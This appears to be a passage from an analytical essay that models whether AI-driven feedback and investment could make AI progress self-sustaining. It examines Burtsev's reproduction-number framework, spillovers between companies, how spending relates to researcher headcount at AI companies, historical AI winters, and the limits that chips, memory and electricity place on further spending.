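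When computing power is fixed and capability is measured as the logarithm of efficiency, the reproduction number equals r. But Burtsev allows for contributions that never reach the next model, perhaps because they fail testing or people have no time to review them. If half of AI's potential contribution is lost this way, an r of 1.2 gives a reproduction number of 0.6.

Two companies can together amplify their progress even if neither could do so alone. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.7, so that a gain of 1 unit at company A leads to further gains there of 0.7, then 0.49, and so on towards zero. If each company's gains also produce gains 0.4 times as large at the other, through published research, shared software or employees who change jobs, then one unit at A leads to 0.7 at A and 0.4 at B, or 1.1 in total. The next round produces 1.21, and the total keeps growing by 10% a round.

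Burtsev arranges these figures in a matrix, which can cover any number of organisations. The field's reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which gains eventually grow in each round. Many weak links can together take the field past the threshold. With ten companies at 0.5 each, this happens if every company's gains produce gains at least 6% as large at each of the others.

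In Burtsev's basic model, a larger budget makes progress faster but leaves the reproduction number unchanged, because it speeds up the feedback and the rise in difficulty equally. This result assumes that the budget doesn't depend on AI progress. If spending rises because AI has improved, the extra spending is part of the feedback and can push the field over the threshold, as in the condition r > 1 − s.

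Cycle time limits how fast an extra gain can be amplified, however large the budget. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months.

Burtsev compares three imaginary fields. He sets one level of capability to represent artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a higher one to represent superintelligence. Without feedback, capability in his equations reaches these levels after 24 and 96 years.

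| Field | Research effort | Cycle time | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed companies | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 years |
| Open field | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 years |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 years |

Every organisation in the open field starts below the threshold, but strong sharing puts the field as a whole above it. The open field reaches superintelligence first despite having the least research effort. Global competition, which has the most effort, reaches AGI first. Burtsev chose all these values for illustration, and the fields differ in several ways at once, so the table cannot show how much sharing matters in reality. The model also assumes that what one company learns from another adds to its own discoveries. If both companies make the same discoveries, sharing adds much less.

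Amplification may also be temporary, because the reproduction number falls as current methods approach their limits. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way such a "growth spurt" can end. Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve, and more investment would then help only if it went into improving the other process.

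The difference between a company and a field also affects the estimate for Anthropic, whose feedback was about 56% as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. The calculation combined efficiency gains from across the industry with the productivity of one company's engineers, so the 56% already includes some of the effect of exchanging ideas with the rest of the field. If it covered only gains inside the company, these exchanges might supply the missing 44%, but adding their full effect to the existing figure would count some of the same ideas twice. Anthropic could spend money on strengthening the exchanges, for example by hiring from competitors, but buying more chips would not do so directly.

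## Does investment follow the size of the research community?

In the models so far, the modeller chooses the investment response, s, or derives it from another assumption. Nobody seems to have measured it directly, but company accounts, staff counts and salaries show how investment and the number of researchers have grown together in AI. Some historical episodes help show which drove the other.

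### Comparing growth rates

The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown around 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) finds that computing power per dollar doubles roughly every two years. These figures imply that training costs rose about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold every two years. In natural logarithms, that is a growth rate of 1.15 a year.

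Staff at leading AI companies grew by about 0.86 a year on the same scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* bases this figure on two growth rates, 0.85 for OpenAI and about 0.88 for AI companies as a group since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Dividing 1.15 by 0.86 gives about 1.3.

The ratio of the two growth rates, 1.3, equals s only if nothing except the size of the community changes the budget. Suppose investors raise spending 3.2-fold a year because they expect large profits, and would do so however many researchers there were. Then s is zero, but the ratio is still 1.3. The difference matters because if s were 1.3, spending alone would be enough to produce a singularity, even without better technology.

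Training costs and staff numbers are also poor proxies for the quantities in the models. Companies spend research money on much more than training their largest model, and the effective research community includes machines as well as staff. If AI doubled what each employee could do within a year, the community would grow by 0.86 + 0.69 = 1.55 in log terms, and the ratio would fall from above 1 to about 0.74.

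More recent company figures give similar ratios. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so it was spending about $7.4 million a year per employee on computing. Employee counts from the press imply that Anthropic's staff has grown about threefold a year and OpenAI's about 1.7-fold. The table compares the growth rates of spending and staff by taking the ratio of their logarithms, though the periods do not match exactly.

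| Spending | Researchers | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training leading models | Staff at leading AI companies | 3.2-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's computing | Anthropic's staff | 4-fold | 3-fold | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's computing | OpenAI's staff, higher estimate | 3-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's computing | OpenAI's staff, lower estimate | 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.1 |
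| Corporate AI investment, 2013–2021 | AI publications | 1.5-fold | 1.07-fold | 6 |

The agreement between the first three rows is partly luck. A different count of OpenAI's staff raises its ratio from 1.3 to 2.1. The last row uses Our World in Data figures, in which the number of AI publications doubled in about a decade while corporate investment rose 30-fold in eight years. A modeller could use these data to defend almost any value of s above 1, and including machines in the count could bring s below 1.

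### How AI companies divide their money

AI companies spend more on computing power than on people. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports, which do not separate staff from other costs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
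|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for research | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | – | 27% | 15% |

OpenAI similarly paid close to half of its $34 billion in 2025 costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

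R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, about 57% of the company's operating costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the same six months. The two figures overlap because Anthropic uses computing power both for research and for serving customers. Even if all the computing had gone to research, about $800 million of the research spending must have gone to other things, presumably mostly people. The true amount is higher because some of the computing was used to serve customers.

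Douglas and Verstyuk estimate that pay makes up about 80% of value added in ordinary research organisations. Value added leaves out purchased services such as rented computers, so comparing AI companies with this figure exaggerates how unusual they are. Still, an AI company can expand its budget several times over without hiring in proportion.

Most of the computing power for research does not run machine researchers either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research computing in one week of July 2026. Much of the rest presumably went to training models and running experiments. In Solomonoff's equations, every dollar buys more researchers, but AI companies spend much of their money on equipment for the researchers they already have.

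### What drives the spending

Investment and the research community could grow together because talented people attract investors, because money attracts talented people, or because expected revenue attracts both. Only the first explanation fits a model in which investment depends on the size of the community.

In some cases, investors clearly follow researchers. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $1 billion when it had ten employees and no product. But investors were paying for the reputation of a few people, so this does not show that investment scales with the number of researchers.

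Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a more general reason for budgets to follow research capacity. New ideas need computing power for experiments, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. One model he uses makes software progress proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

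If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast if research computing stays the same, and four times as fast if it also quadruples. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

A company that followed this incentive exactly would have an investment response of about 1 for research computing. But the incentive doesn't show that companies actually respond this way. Anthropic could have bought the same computing power because its revenue was rising, even if AI had not helped its researchers.

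There is also evidence that money attracts people. Staff at leading AI companies has more than doubled each year, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that total research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The companies must therefore be hiring many people from universities, other industries and each other. This means the number of researchers results from spending, so using it to predict spending reverses cause and effect.

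Expected revenue probably explains more of the recent growth than either of the other two. In 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue, MiniMax six times and Z.ai nearly twelve times. Investors covered the difference because they expected revenue to grow, and it did. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*.

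Spending can also change much faster than staff numbers. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's computing expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 2.2 times the quarterly average for the first half of the year. That rise took about four and a half months, in which a staff growing threefold a year would have grown by only about half. The size of the research community cannot explain such a jump unless s is close to 2. A shortage of computing power is a more likely cause, since Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices.

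Spending may also respond directly to efficiency. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the cost of computing as falling steeply while usage rises even faster, so total spending keeps climbing. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Such a budget would rise with x even if the number of researchers stayed the same.

### The AI winters as a test

Separating the three explanations requires a case in which investment and the number of researchers stopped moving together. AI has had two such periods, the "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000 (the longer of two common datings for the second). In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on the field in 1973, and the government then withdrew support from most AI research groups. In the US, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987.

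In the AI winters, funders cut budgets before the research community had shrunk, because they had changed their minds about what the research would achieve. If budgets depended only on the size of the community, they would not have fallen until the community did. The winters therefore count against any model that ties investment to community size by a fixed rule. They do not show that s is zero, because investors who are equally hopeful about a small field and a large one may still give more to the large one.

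If money attracts talent, a cut in funding should eventually shrink the field and slow its progress. Douglas and Verstyuk compared long-run output, including papers, patents and the strength of chess programs, with a formula that gives computing power a weight of 0.2 and the number of workers a weight of 0.8. They remark in a footnote that the AI winters do not seem to be outliers, even though funding fell.

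This is weak evidence that funding didn't matter. Their main series has only one observation per decade before 2000, so a six-year slump could fall between two of them. They also use measures of workers and computing power that cover much more than AI, and they assume that AI always receives the same fraction of the computing power, so a cut in AI funding would barely show up in their data.

Even so, progress might have continued. Douglas and Verstyuk find that the growth of computing power came almost entirely from falling prices rather than higher spending. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a laboratory that loses half its computing budget can buy as much computing power two years later as it could before the cut. Many researchers also carried on in neighbouring fields or under other names, such as machine learning.

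Investment has played a larger part since then. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had revenue equal to 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022. This is a rough measure, since Nvidia also sells chips for games and has customers outside the US. But a collapse in confidence would probably slow AI more today than it did in 1987, because cheaper computing now accounts for less of the growth.

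### Whether a larger budget buys more research

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Austan Goolsbee (1998) used US survey data on pay to examine how far extra research money only raises salaries. He found that government research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

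Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government spending produces might be 30 to 50% too high. If they are 50% too high, a 15% rise in spending buys only about 10% more research, and the rest goes on higher pay. In the earlier notation for scarcity, this corresponds to φ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. A budget that grew in proportion to the community would then have the same effect as one with s between 0.5 and 0.7. He also pointed out that higher wages raise costs for companies that receive no government money, so public spending can crowd out private research.

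AI companies have competed for a small number of experienced researchers, and pay has risen to very high levels. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

A rough estimate from Anthropic's accounts is that stock awards averaged about $200,000 per employee in the third quarter of 2026, in addition to salary. Its adjusted profit for the quarter was 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. The difference of about $3.1 billion consists of stock awards and charitable contributions. Sacra puts the charges for matching employees' donations at about $2 billion, which leaves roughly $1.1 billion for stock awards. The average includes employees who do no research,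 and leading researchers probably earn much more.

Such pay makes sense for companies with high revenue per employee. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the annual figure in May 2026 at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. But the field gains no researchers when one company hires from another. A company may therefore hire talented people quite easily, while the money it spends on them adds little to the effective research community as a whole.

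Scarcity looks much less serious over decades. Douglas and Verstyuk found that real wages in AI-relevant computing occupations had kept a constant premium over the average US wage since 1970, even though the number of workers grew greatly. More people trained for these jobs as demand rose. So φ may be close to zero for ordinary computing staff over decades, and very large for a few hundred experienced researchers over a year or two. Models of rapid AI progress cover a year or two, when scarcity matters most, but they also assume that machines can replace the scarce people.

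### Whether larger fields progress faster

A larger field strengthens the feedback loop in these models only if it improves technology faster. Bloom and colleagues found that US research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had declined. Each unit of research effort therefore contributed about 1/41 as much to growth as it had in the 1930s. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

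Rising pay does not explain this result. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so spending that only raised salaries did not count as more research.

These results are consistent with extra researchers being useful. Chip research became larger and more difficult over the same decades, and the 18-fold increase in effort may have kept progress steady. We can infer only r from steady trends like these, not λ and β separately.

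In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) dispute the usual view that ideas are getting harder to find. In 45 years of data on US companies, they found that researchers had become more productive at generating patents, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. They attribute the slowdown in growth to other causes. If they are right, economy-wide productivity is a misleading measure of research. But patents are also an imperfect measure, because companies can change how readily they apply for them. The paper also does not refute Bloom and colleagues' evidence on chips, which comes from measuring the technology itself.

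Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu offer another reply in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. As research employs more people, it attracts some who are less suited to it, and average ability falls. That decline would account for some of the apparent increase in the difficulty of research. Copies of a machine researcher are all as able as the original, so AI forecasts based on estimates from human researchers could understate how productive machine research would be.

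A field's size may also slow its progress. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that published more papers each year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. The list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely to become widely cited. Chu and Evans suggest that readers faced with too many papers rely on the well-known ones, which makes it harder for a new idea to get enough attention to spread.

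If this applies to AI research, λ would fall as the field grows, whereas it is constant in the models. Growth in the community would then speed up progress less and less, much as in Trammell's argument about the limits of parallel work.

But citations measure attention rather than progress. Chu and Evans also used an index of how far new papers displace the work they build on. Alexander Petersen and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* that values of this index tend to fall simply because papers cite more references than they used to. Large fields can also change direction, as AI did. AI researchers were already publishing many thousands of papers a year in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, and within a few years it had replaced the standard methods for processing language.

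Douglas and Verstyuk's measures show that the number of papers has little to do with the rate of progress. AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the long run, but their index of results on machine-learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. The index combines 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets and also rises when researchers introduce new pairs, so a growing field could raise it without improving performance on existing benchmarks.

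Publication counts have become even less informative since researchers began using AI to help write papers. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv reported that submissions were rising and that a growing number of papers had little content.

Submissions can rise this way even if the number of researchers stays the same. A modeller who measured the research community by counting its papers would then mistake a change in writing for growth in research capacity. The added papers may even slow research if people have to spend more time finding the useful ones.

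### How far spending can still rise

Anthropic cannot increase its computing budget fourfold a year for long. Starting from a yearly rate of about $39 billion, the budget would pass $770 billion in just over two years and exceed the world's present annual output in less than six. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), $770 billion is the projected combined capital spending of the largest cloud companies in 2026.

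The cloud companies' spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, growing about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep expanding at the same pace after that, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or use savings, so their spending depends more on confidence than on what they already earn.

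Hutcheson (2026) concluded in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic held $131 billion. That would pay for about 15 months of computing if spending kept growing fourfold a year and the company had no revenue. Revenue currently covers nearly all its costs, so the money should last considerably longer.

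Chip production sets a tighter limit on the industry as a whole. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power is not used for frontier AI, so one company can still grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI adds that a large acceleration in chip production would require dramatic changes in the economy, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

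In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. If that increase reflects higher memory prices, some of the money companies add to their budgets goes to memory makers without buying more chips. Anthropic's experience also suggests that computing power has become scarcer. The ratio of its revenue to its computing expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third, mainly because of expensive short-term computing.

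Electricity is a different kind of limit, because it makes up only a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the cloud companies spent their entire $770 billion on such centres, they would add about 20 gigawatts of demand. Running constantly, these centres would use roughly 4% as much electricity as the United States does now, and another year of spending at that level would add the same amount again.

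Companies could easily afford to pay twice as much for this electricity, but new power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Until they are ready, a company with a larger budget can outbid competitors for sites that already have power, but this doesn't increase the field's total computing power.
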